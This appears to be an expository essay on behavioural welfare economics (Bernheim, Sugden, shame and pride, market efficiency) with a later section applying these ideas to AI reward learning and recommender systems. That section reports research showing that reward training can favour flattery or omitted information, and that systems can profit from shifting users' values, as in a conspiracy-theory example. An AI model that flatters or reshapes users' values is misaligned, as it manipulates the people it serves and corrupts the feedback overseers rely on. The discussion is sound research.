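When people's choices conflict, asking them which one to respect only gives us another choice made in particular circumstances. Suppose someone wants salad for dinner when asked at noon, but cake when dinner comes. If we ask at noon which choice should count, we get the noon view again. We could then ask whether that answer should count, but this would be a further choice, and Bernheim and Rangel see no logical place for the series to stop.

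Their rule helps when people are wrong about a norm. In the Saudi experiment, for example, a planner could discard the choices of men who had misjudged their neighbours' opinions. But the rule does not resolve the apple conflict, because the guest counted the apples correctly both times.

The economist Robert Sugden thinks discarding choices brings back an assumption that behavioural economists should have given up. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) defend an earlier paper in which they accused behavioural welfare economists of "preference purification". In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden describes the assumed person as an inner rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Without the errors, this agent would choose consistently. Sugden objects that nobody has explained how real people would reason their way to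 those consistent preferences.

Bernheim (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. As Sugden reports the argument, Bernheim counts only mistakes of fact or logic as errors, never a person's direct judgement of what matters. In Bernheim's example, Norma picks a yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. It contains pears, and if she had looked, she would have picked the red box of apples. Sugden agrees that correcting this mistake may be unobjectionable.

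Bernheim and Sugden disagree about an experiment on compound interest by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi. Suppose Norma would give up $120 today for a promise of $197 in ten years, but only $100 for an investment of $100 that grows at 7 per cent a year for ten years. Both pay $197 at the end. If Norma fails a test on compound interest, the researchers treat $120 as her correct valuation. Sugden replies that a final sum and a rate of return are like two languages for describing the same investment, and neither is more correct.

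Sugden is right that the equivalence doesn't tell us which valuation to use. But if Norma thinks the investment will grow to $170 because she forgot about interest on the interest, she has a false belief about what she will receive. We could find out by asking her what sum she expects. If she has no belief about the final sum and simply reacts to "7 per cent", she has made no factual error to correct, and Sugden's objection is much stronger.

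The philosopher Johanna Thoma also defends Bernheim and Rangel. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021), Thoma looks for a way to respect people's own standards even though their choices are inconsistent. According to Sugden, Thoma would rely on the preferences people would reach if they were well informed and reasoned ideally from their current subjective interests. Sugden answers that those interests may depend on the context as much as the choices do. Carla's case fits both views, because we cannot tell from her choices whether the calorie counts change what matters to her. If they do, she has no fixed set of interests from which to reason.

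### Which motives count

A planner who knows people's motives still has to decide whether satisfying each motive benefits the chooser and, separately, whether that motive should influence policy.

Concern for others creates a risk of double counting. Suppose a ramp would be worth 10 to Mia and cost Noah 12, and each cares half as much about the other's gains and losses as about their own.

| | Own gain or loss | Concern for the other | Total |
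|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Noah | −12 | 5 | −7 |
| Sum | −2 | −1 | −3 |

The ramp fails the test whether or not their concern for each other is counted. An analyst who added Noah's concern for Mia but forgot hers for him would get 10 − 12 + 5 = 3 and approve the ramp. More generally, if each of n people gives the same weight α to everybody else's net benefit, the total is (1 + α(n − 1)) times the sum of their own net benefits. As long as α is not negative, equal concern for others can make the total larger or smaller but cannot change its sign.

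When some people receive more concern than others, counting that concern as welfare can favour them. If two patients need the same dose of medicine and one has five devoted relatives, counting the relatives' distress favours that patient. The distress is real, so it belongs in an account of welfare, but a hospital may still think it unfair to allocate medicine by popularity. Gil's $50, by contrast, does not measure any gain to Gil. It is better evidence of what Gil thinks society should do, and a planner can treat it as a contribution to that debate.

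Compliance with a norm may likewise reflect a person's welfare or only a duty they accept. One person in the dictator game gave 2 units out of 10 and kept 8 because, with the norm term included, that split had a utility of 8.6 and keeping everything had a utility of 7. This utility function predicts the same choice whether the norm term represents guilt and satisfaction or a duty the person accepts without feeling better for doing it. Suppose a new rule forbids sharing. If the norm term represents guilt and satisfaction, the rule lowers this person's welfare by 1.6. If it represents a duty, their welfare depends on the money, and the rule raises it by 2.

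Shame and pride are feelings, so they affect welfare, and two campaigns that produce the same behaviour can change welfare in opposite directions. In the example from Saruya and Yagasaki's model, refusing was at first worth 3 to the potential donor. Giving out of shame was worth 0, and giving out of pride was worth 4. A charity that looked only at donations would rate a campaign that shames people as highly as one that makes them proud to give.

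The timing of a campaign can reveal some of the harm. Saruya and Yagasaki use their model to explain a laboratory finding by David Klinowski. People gave more when they were told about others' high donations after agreeing to take part, but were less likely to take part when they were told beforehand.

Malice is the clearest case of a motive that can benefit the chooser and still not deserve weight in the social total. If someone gains 4 units of welfare from seeing a neighbour lose 3, harming the neighbour raises the simple sum. The economist John Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the total because, he argued, we count other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require us to help them hurt another. This exclusion is a moral judgement about policy and doesn't imply that the malicious person gets no pleasure.

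### Putting a price on pride and shame

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, estimated what public recognition is worth to people in money. In their field experiment, members of a YMCA gym network in North Carolina joined a month-long programme to encourage attendance. The researchers told some of them that participants would receive an email at the end listing their names and attendance. The others' attendance stayed private.

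Before the month began, participants said how much they would pay to be publicly recognised, or to avoid it, for each number of visits they might make. Each participant's answers had a small chance of determining whether they were recognised, which gave them a reason to be honest. The researchers usually assigned recognition at random, so they could compare similar people with and without it.

In a 2019 version of the paper, Butera and colleagues reported that recognition raised attendance by 17 to 23 per cent. People who came often valued it, while those who rarely came would have paid to avoid it. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how pride and shame change with the number of visits. For example, suppose three members make 2, 6 and 10 visits, and the average of 6 produces neither pride nor shame.

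| Visits | Value of recognition if each visit matters equally | Value if falling short matters more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$4 | −$6 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 |
| 10 | $4 | $3 |
| Total | $0 | −$3 |

In the second case, which the researchers found at the gym, the curve relating visits to the value of recognition is concave, meaning that it flattens as visits increase. They estimated that extending recognition to the network's whole membership would raise attendance by 19 to 23 per cent, but destroy $1.23 to $2.15 of value for every dollar of cash incentives needed to produce the same increase. Cash would have been a transfer from the gym to its members, whereas nobody receives the value that is lost when shame exceeds pride.

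That estimate is not enough to decide whether the gym should publish attendance, since members might gain enough in health to justify the shame. If the programme is extended and everyone attends more, each member also has to come more often to avoid looking lazy, so a small trial may not show the full effect.

Butera and colleagues also ran three experiments in which people earned money for charity by scoring points in a task. Participants worked under three conditions: with anonymous scores, with anonymous scores and payment for themselves, and with a chance that others would see their score. They also answered 18 questions about how much recognition would be worth to them at different scores. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the results from the original data and code. The last two columns below are calculated from the curves fitted to participants' answers.

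| Sample | Participants | Average score, anonymous | Increase with recognition | Score at which recognition is worth $0 | Worth of recognition at the average recognised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 968 | 808 | 104 | about 540 | $0.38 |
| Berkeley laboratory | 384 | 990 | 135 | about 980 | $0.43 |
| Boston University class | 118 | 816 | 116 | about 1,480 | −$2.00 |

Recognition increased effort by 13 to 14 per cent in every sample, but its value to someone with an average score ranged from a small gain to a large loss. The Boston students' standard was so high that a student with an average score would have paid to stay anonymous. A manager who saw only the effect on effort could not have distinguished the Boston students from the other groups.

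Fries found two minor coding errors, neither of which overturned the paper's conclusions. Correcting one raised the estimated curvature for the online sample from 0.245 to 0.394, so recognition is somewhat less favourable in that sample than the original estimate implied. Fries did not re-examine the gym experiment. Participants also differed widely in how they valued recognition, which a single curve for each sample does not show.

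### When a policy changes people's values

So far the values used to judge a policy have stayed fixed. Now suppose a town considers closing its centre to cars. Residents currently like to drive in, but after a few years without traffic they would come to value quiet streets more than the convenience of driving.

| | Centre open to cars | Centre closed to cars |
|---|---|---|
| By residents' present values | 6 | 3 |
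| By the values they would acquire | 4 | 9 |

The closure is a change for the worse judged by residents' old values, but an improvement judged by their new ones. In annual votes, residents who had never lived with the closure would reject it and those who had would keep it, so each arrangement would look right to the people used to it.

The proposed yardsticks give different answers:

| Yardstick | Verdict on the closure |
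|---|---|
| Present values | reject, 3 against 6 |
| Values after the policy | accept, 9 against 4 |
| Each outcome by the values it produces | accept, 9 against 6 |
| Agreement between old and new values | no verdict |
| Pettigrew's weighted average | accept if the new values' weight exceeds 3/8 |
| Whether the new values are an improvement | depends on how residents acquired them |

Using present values respects what residents would agree to now, but it would have blocked many changes that people came to value. Using the new values makes it too easy to justify a policy that changes people's values. A government could, for example, justify teaching its citizens to enjoy obedience. Judging each outcome by the values it produces has the same weakness, and it also requires putting the 6 and the 9 on a common scale even though they come from people with different standards.

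Applying Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity idea to old and new values avoids favouring either, but it gives no answer when a policy changes people's minds. Pettigrew's average does give an answer, but someone must first choose the weights, and the criteria of improvement can help with that choice. The new values deserve considerable weight if residents come to like the closure because they discover that their children can walk to school safely, but very little if the council simply banned complaints until people stopped making them.

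This matters for poverty because people's preferences can adapt to it. After a year without meat, Julia said she no longer wanted it. A planner who used her present values would conclude that restoring her income did little for her diet, and that conclusion would look stronger the longer she had been poor.

### Opportunities, capabilities and evidence

Sugden would avoid these problems by not measuring welfare. He argues that economists should advise citizens on arrangements they could each agree to, rather than advise a planner who decides what is good for them. Such citizens have an interest in more opportunity, even if their preferences change or conflict. For example, a 30-year-old can prefer a larger pension without knowing whether she will want to spend it at 70 on a cruise or on stray dogs.

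Sugden has a more exact criterion for markets. For any exchange that a group of people could make among themselves with what they own, the market must either allow that result or offer at least one of them something plainly better. Suppose Ida has apples, Jon has pears, and both can trade one for one at market prices. They are free to swap four apples for four pears. The criterion doesn't require the market to allow a swap of four apples for three pears, because Ida could get four pears elsewhere. Sugden shows that every competitive equilibrium satisfies the criterion, whatever people's preferences are.

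The reluctant donor is a difficult case for this approach. Being asked adds the option of giving at the door but leaves the donor at −4 instead of 0. An account that assumes more options are never worse misses that harm. Sugden admits to having said relatively little about people who want to restrict their own future options. In another example, a new hypermarket changes its customers' preferences, which then spread to other residents of the town and weaken their sense of control over their lives. Sugden also accepts that *The Community of Advantage* does not consider such effects.

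Sen's capability approach assesses what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat the same amount, but only the first could have eaten more. The approach would therefore count Julia's loss even though she is content with lentils. It can also take account of norms. Sen often cites Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in eighteenth-century England needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. The ability to appear without shame may matter everywhere, but the goods it requires depend on local norms.

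But somebody has to decide which capabilities matter and how to trade them against each other. Sen leaves much of this to public discussion, which can reproduce the norms that narrowed people's wishes in the first place. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum instead proposes a list, which can include things that some of those people don't value.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare and denies that satisfying them is what makes someone better off. The evidence is good when people are concerned with their own interests and are good judges of them. This view fits the richer model best. Ana's usual order is decent evidence that she benefits from tea, but Gil's donation is poor evidence of a benefit to Gil, who wasn't seeking one. Economists who adopt this view still need a separate account of what welfare is.

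### The charge of paternalism

All of these departures from choice can be criticised as paternalistic, because someone other than the chooser decides which choices or motives count. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call their own position libertarian paternalism, which Sunstein describes as steering people in certain directions while preserving their freedom of choice. They want to make people better off by their own standards, for example by changing a default that people can still reject.

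Sugden asks whether the people concerned would accept that they had made a mistake. Most would admit to not reading the small print of an insurance contract, and might welcome a regulator who made the important clauses prominent. Sunstein also supports rules that require more fuel-efficient cars, because he thinks buyers give too little attention to running costs. Sugden replies that a case based on citizens' own agreement requires buyers themselves to believe they overlook those costs. This is a fair demand when the claim is that buyers would be better off by their own standards. It wouldn't apply to a case based on pollution, because pollution harms other people.

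A judgement about someone's welfare also doesn't by itself permit anyone to interfere. We can say that Gil would have been better off with the dinner and still think it would be wrong to stop the donation. Some policies already impose shame, and whoever adopts them would have to justify it. A gym that emails attendance figures to everyone has chosen to use its members' feelings, so asking how much this hurts them is hardly paternalistic. The opt-out box on the fund-raisers' flyer halved the estimated harm of the visits by giving households more control.

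### What remains of market efficiency

The standard argument for markets is the first welfare theorem. Under certain conditions, including competition and the absence of external effects such as pollution, no feasible alternative would make everybody better off than a competitive equilibrium. The usual proofs assume consistent preferences, but Bernheim and Rangel prove a version that allows almost any pattern of choice, so long as firms maximise profit and the planner discards no choices when judging welfare.

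To prove this by contradiction, suppose some feasible alternative gave everybody a bundle of goods that they unambiguously choose over their present one. Nobody could have afforded their alternative bundle, because they would not then have chosen their present one. At market prices, the alternative bundles must therefore cost more in total than everybody's combined budget. Producing them would bring firms more profit than they now make, which is impossible because firms already make as much profit as they can.

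The theorem still holds because P\* ranks so few options for people whose choices conflict. Suppose two neighbours each own a large car, which costs 3 more than its extra comfort is worth. Either neighbour would feel shame equivalent to losing 5 if they had a small car and the other had a large one, but none if both cars were small.

| | Neighbour has a small car | Neighbour has a large car |
|---|---|---|
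| Small car | 0 | −5 |
| Large car | −3 | −3 |

If both have large cars, neither will switch alone, although each would gain 3 if they switched together. If we treat the neighbour's car as an ancillary condition, each person sometimes chooses a small car over a large one and sometimes a large one over a small one, so P\* doesn't rank either above the other and the large cars count as efficient. If we count the shame as part of welfare, each large car harms the neighbour as pollution would, and the theorem's conditions fail.

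A competitive market may also be inefficient when the planner discards some of people's choices. This can happen in a drug market if people buy the drug when cues have distorted their forecasts and the planner judges their welfare by what they choose at other times. Bernheim and Rangel see this as a new class of market failure.

Sugden's result doesn't depend on consistent preferences or on which choices count, but it concerns the range of exchanges open to people, given what they start with. It does not show that they benefit from what they choose, or that the initial distribution is fair. Neither result covers how markets affect people's values, which was Bowles's concern. Both theorems would still apply if the neighbours had come to care about large cars only because they lived among people who bought them.

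## Use in AI systems that learn from people

Developers who train AI systems on people's choices face the same problem as welfare economists, with the added difficulty that the system acts on what it infers. The problem arises in reward learning and in engagement-based recommendation, where a platform predicts how each user will respond to each post and ranks posts accordingly.

Recommender systems and reward models trained on human ratings both treat a choice as evidence that the person wants more of the same. Suppose three people watch a video to the end. Kemal enjoyed it, Lena thought her colleagues would expect her to have seen it, and Omar had meant to go to bed an hour earlier. The platform records three complete viewings and recommends similar videos to all three people. Someone rating a chatbot's answers may prefer a cautious one because they value caution or because their employer's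 guidelines require it, and the fitted reward function is the same in either case.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79 per cent did not define values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximising utility. They chose the papers from those citing four influential works on training AI with human feedback, so research on alignment as a whole may be more varied.

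### Consuming more than one wants

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to benefit its users but observes only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the crisps in a bowl, which the host then refills. The guest may be pleased, or may wish the host had taken the bowl away.

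Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model measures benefit by the reflective side's preferences. It uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive side go straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

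For someone who visits the platform, the expected benefit and session length are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user still gets value from the content. The second covers the time after that, when only impulse keeps them there and they lose W on each item. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away.

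Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | about 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | about 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

If sessions grow from 10 items to 14, the platform can't tell from their length whether the content got better or became harder to stop watching. If the platform keeps making content harder to stop watching, sessions grow until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when this is the only thing the platform can change, the content that maximises session length leaves users with no net benefit.

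Moreish content isn't always bad. If v also rose by 0.4 times p, the benefit would rise from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5. It would then fall to 0 at about p = 0.9, where sessions would be longest, at nearly 19 items. A platform therefore needs to know what kind of content it has before it can interpret longer sessions.

Return visits are better evidence than session length, because in this model the reflective side decides whether to visit. But they show only that the expected benefit isn't negative. Someone who gets a benefit of 1 from each visit returns just as someone who gets 7 does. The reflective side may also be a poor judge. Omar might think he should watch documentaries because his friends do, but get more out of the comedies he is embarrassed to like.

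### What users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement matches what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, which at the time ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. For each user, they collected the first ten posts from this ranking and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

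The 2023 version of the paper by Milli and colleagues gives the differences between the engagement ranking and the most recent posts, in standard deviations:

| Outcome, as judged by the reader | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
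| Reader's view of their opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

Participants did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked the collected posts by what each participant said they wanted. This selection was less angry, partisan and hostile, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the participant's views.

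People's answers can reflect norms as well. Someone may enjoy an angry post and still say they don't want more like it, because they think they shouldn't want it. The gap between engagement and stated preferences therefore doesn't measure impulse alone, but it does show that a platform can't substitute one for the other. Many platforms already include predicted survey answers in their rankings, according to a workshop of experts from seven platforms that Milli and colleagues cite, although engagement still dominates.

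*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap on X, formerly Twitter, in late 2024. The researchers asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and measured which values appeared in the posts available to them. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

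Replies may explain part of this mismatch. The posts that people liked or shared tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that learned from these arguments would show users more posts they disagreed with. But Epstein and colleagues analysed only 961 engagement events, few of them replies, from 149 people, and they have not tested the explanation causally. If the explanation is right, a platform could reduce the mismatch by giving replies less weight.

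### The case for thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing different data would not by itself solve the problem. A preference ranking can reflect anything that influences behaviour, and correcting it requires judgements that the ranking doesn't contain. For example, a developer who wants to exclude addicted or uninformed choices must decide what counts as addiction or adequate information. Even asking the right questions requires some idea of what values are. To find out whether someone has integrity, an interviewer has to know to ask how they choose between telling the truth and being kind.

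Edelman and colleagues also criticise the main alternative, stating values in ordinary language. AI developers do this in prompts, published specifications and "constitutions", which are lists of principles for a model to follow. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to "be helpful", and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers so that the student passes, withhold them so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so the response depends on patterns in the training data. Text collected from the public can also contain slogans such as "family values", which may express political loyalty as much as a considered value.

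*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a model's words alone are weak evidence of the norms it has learned. The researchers trained three small language models on rules about fairness and cheating taken from Reddit communities, or on reversed versions of those rules. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether a personal assistant should reveal a secret that its user was keeping from a partner. Models trained on the reversed rules tended to justify concealment by self-interest, but used phrases associated with safety, such as "setting boundaries". Instructions in the prompt could suppress or bring out this behaviour. The reversal was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data has such effects.

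The criticism of text applies less well to recent constitutions and specifications, which contain some of the structure that Edelman and colleagues want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes documents that contain priorities, prohibitions and strategies for resolving conflicts. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models also discusses when to follow rules and when to use judgement.

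A thick model of value limits what can count as a value or norm in the first place. Edelman and colleagues group the possible limits under four headings:

| Constraint | What it admits | What it filters out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject or form | considerations that are part of living well, such as close friendship | mere means to an end, such as acquiring wealth |
| Connection to real situations and practices | rules that a community accepts, and values people have formed by facing moral choices | passing trends and principles too vague to guide cooperation |
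| Basic fitness | considerations that hold up from many standpoints, and rules people can justify to each other | local or momentary preferences |
| Improvement | values that correct an error or omission in earlier ones | drift caused by pressure or manipulation |

For example, an assistant using the first constraint would not record "watching videos" as one of Omar's values. It might ask what he hopes to get from them and learn that he likes having something to laugh about with his sister. It could then suggest one video to send her instead of twenty more for him to watch.

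These constraints also involve judgements, and Edelman and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a particular view of what values are. Its advantage over a ranking is that people can inspect and dispute that view.

Edelman and colleagues also grant that utility functions can "technically" represent social behaviour. Krupka and Weber's function does this with norm ratings, and Alger and Weibull's does it with a Kantian term. But Edelman and colleagues object that such functions leave out what the behaviour means. A utility function can include a reward for clapping after a concert, but not the fact that audiences clap to express appreciation. The omission matters little when predicting who will clap in a concert hall. It matters more if the concert is online and the performers can't hear the audience, because someone who understands the point of clapping might send a message of thanks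 instead.

A defender of utility functions could follow Dietrich and List and make "expresses appreciation" a property of both actions, so that the function also handles the online concert. But the modeller would then have to supply the meaning of clapping, which is the information that thick models are supposed to represent. The mathematics therefore matters less to this dispute than where the properties come from and who can challenge them.

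The practical evidence is limited. The moral graph is one of the few implementations, and Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical. They also list as an open question whether values collected their way can reliably guide an AI system's behaviour. The distinction between thick and thin may also be hard to apply. Smart and colleagues, who used "thick" in a related sense for descriptions of values that include their social context, agreed on how to classify a paper only 52.8 per cent of the time. A useful test would give one assistant people's values as plain text and another the same values in structured form, and compare how well each handled situations nobody had mentioned.

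### When the system changes the values it serves

If an AI system can change a person's values, better representations of those values don't settle which ones it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by making the reward function, R_θ, depend on the person's state of mind, θ. R_θ gives the person's evaluation of what the AI does. Each action can change both the outside world and θ, so the same action can be bad by the person's present standards and good by their later ones.

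In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. His original self would rate each showing at −100. After the first one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and would rate each at 100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 and the system has three opportunities to show him a theory.

| Whose evaluation counts | Value of showing all three | What the system does |
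|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | shows nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | shows all three |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | shows all three |

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these objectives, although the match depends on some simplifications. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time rely on the user's reaction at each moment. RLHF can resemble the last row, because people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them. An answer that wins them over by flattery or by omitting awkward information can therefore earn a high reward.

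Using the person's initial values fails if those values were already distorted, even though it seems safer. If developers learned the reward function after Bob became a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and try to restore his belief if he began to doubt. Serving initial values can also lead the person into a life that they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. If an AI system helped him become one, he would dislike the life, but a system serving his initial values would keep encouraging him to write.

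They also examine five other objectives:

| Objective | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Use the values the person would have had without the AI | gives up on helping people improve on those values |
| Serve the person's values at each moment, but forbid any influence on them | often leaves the AI doing nothing |
| Consider only the next reaction | still rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
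| Choose one privileged set of values | somebody has to decide which set is right |
| Act only if every set of values the person could come to hold favours it over inaction, or is neutral | may rule out everything except inaction |

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing from changing someone's outlook over months, but it will use misleading headlines. One that plans further ahead can learn that such headlines reduce users' trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But the longer horizon also lets it benefit from changing what users want.

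Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable. Suppose the system encourages a shy person to join a choir, and they dread the first rehearsal but love all the later ones. The numbers could be identical to Bob's, yet most people would think the encouragement did some good. How the change came about is what matters, as with Julia's farm visit and the sect. A system that required every possible set of values to agree would never suggest the choir.

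Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as controlling AI's influence over time, rather than satisfying one set of preferences. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. This lets developers treat an advertisement that makes someone hungry differently from a companion app that changes what kind of person they want to be.

### An assistant that learns from the past

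Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study the opposite danger, which is that AI might keep people's values from changing. Each person in their model has values V, and a personal assistant has an estimate M of those values. The values change as follows:

V(t+1) = V(t) + exploration + w_soc(V̄ − V(t)) + α(M(t) − V(t)) + w_learn(E(t) − V(t))

Exploration is a small random change. The other three terms pull the person towards the average values of their neighbours, V̄, the assistant's estimate, M, and the values best suited to present conditions, E. This is a specific version of the function G in equation (2). The assistant updates its own estimate by

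M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

where λ is how fast it learns. For example, suppose someone's position on one value is 0.4, while their neighbours average 0.6, the assistant's estimate is 0.2 and the best position is 1. With the researchers' default settings, neighbours add 0.01, the assistant subtracts 0.02 and learning adds 0.03. Ignoring exploration, the person moves to 0.42, compared with 0.44 without the assistant.

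Now suppose E moves steadily at speed s. In the long run, the person and the assistant move at the same speed. The assistant's estimate can do so only if it stays s/λ behind the person, since its update is λ times that gap. The person's learning then has to produce the movement s and also overcome the assistant's backward pull of αs/λ. Leaving out neighbours and exploration, the person's distance behind E is therefore

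lag = s(1 + α/λ)/w_learn

With the default learning weight of 0.05 and a speed of 0.002, this gives:

| Assistant's pull, α | Assistant's learning rate, λ | Person's lag behind E | Assistant's lag behind person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

In the first three rows, the assistant matches the person's values equally well, however far both have fallen behind. In the model, people use an assistant more when it matches their values, so they have no reason to stop using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch.

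They also prove that in this setting the total loss always rises with α, so any fixed positive α adds to the loss. They call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α can be seen as AI influence. In the equation, the assistant affects values only by pulling people towards its record of their past, so it is unsurprising that a weaker pull is better when E keeps moving. The theorem doesn't show that an assistant becomes more harmful as it understands its user better, and the last row of the table shows that faster learning reduces the lag.

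The researchers ran simulations that had 1,000 users by default and represented values in 60 dimensions. After a sudden shift in E, groups with a stronger pull from their assistants took longer to regain 90 per cent of their previous utility. Recovery was especially slow when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After a very large shift, users with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with an α of 0.5 remained far behind for the rest of the 150-step simulation and kept using their assistants.

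Tomašev and colleagues' equations imply that the second group, which they describe as trapped, would eventually catch up if E stopped moving. For a single user with the default learning rates, the slow part of the gap halves about every 32 steps when α is 0.1, and every 89 steps when it is 0.5. Lock-in in this model is therefore mostly a delay, though it can still be serious if conditions change again before people have adjusted.

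The slowdown can also spread to institutions. In an extension of the model, outside events move E, and E also moves towards the population's average values. Without assistants, E moves at half the speed of the outside trend if institutions respond to people as strongly as people learn from conditions. With assistants, it moves at a third of the trend's speed when α and λ are both 0.1, and at a seventh when α is 0.5 and λ is still 0.1. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

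A very strong social pull also removes diversity between groups. If the best values for two groups are +1 and −1, it brings both groups to 0, which suits neither. This result doesn't depend on AI, because when E is constant, the assistants' estimates come to match their users and the assistants' pull disappears.

In the model, E represents both the values that experience leads people to and the values that would serve them best. The delays require only the first role. If E stood for the values promoted by a propaganda campaign, a strong assistant would slow people's conversion in the same way. The claim that delay reduces utility and the theorem that the total loss rises with α both require the second role. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that attachment to past values could protect people when society is eroding human rights.

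The equation also has no term for the reasons or evidence an assistant might offer. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's existing belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months.

Their proposed remedy relies most heavily on the assumption that E is best. An adaptive assistant would reduce its pull, and update its estimate faster, whenever its user was far from E. To do this, it would need to know which values suit present conditions better than the user's do. Tomašev and colleagues say developers would have to use indirect signals instead. If those signals were engagement or the user's later approval, the assistant could again earn a reward for changing people in ways they would originally have rejected.
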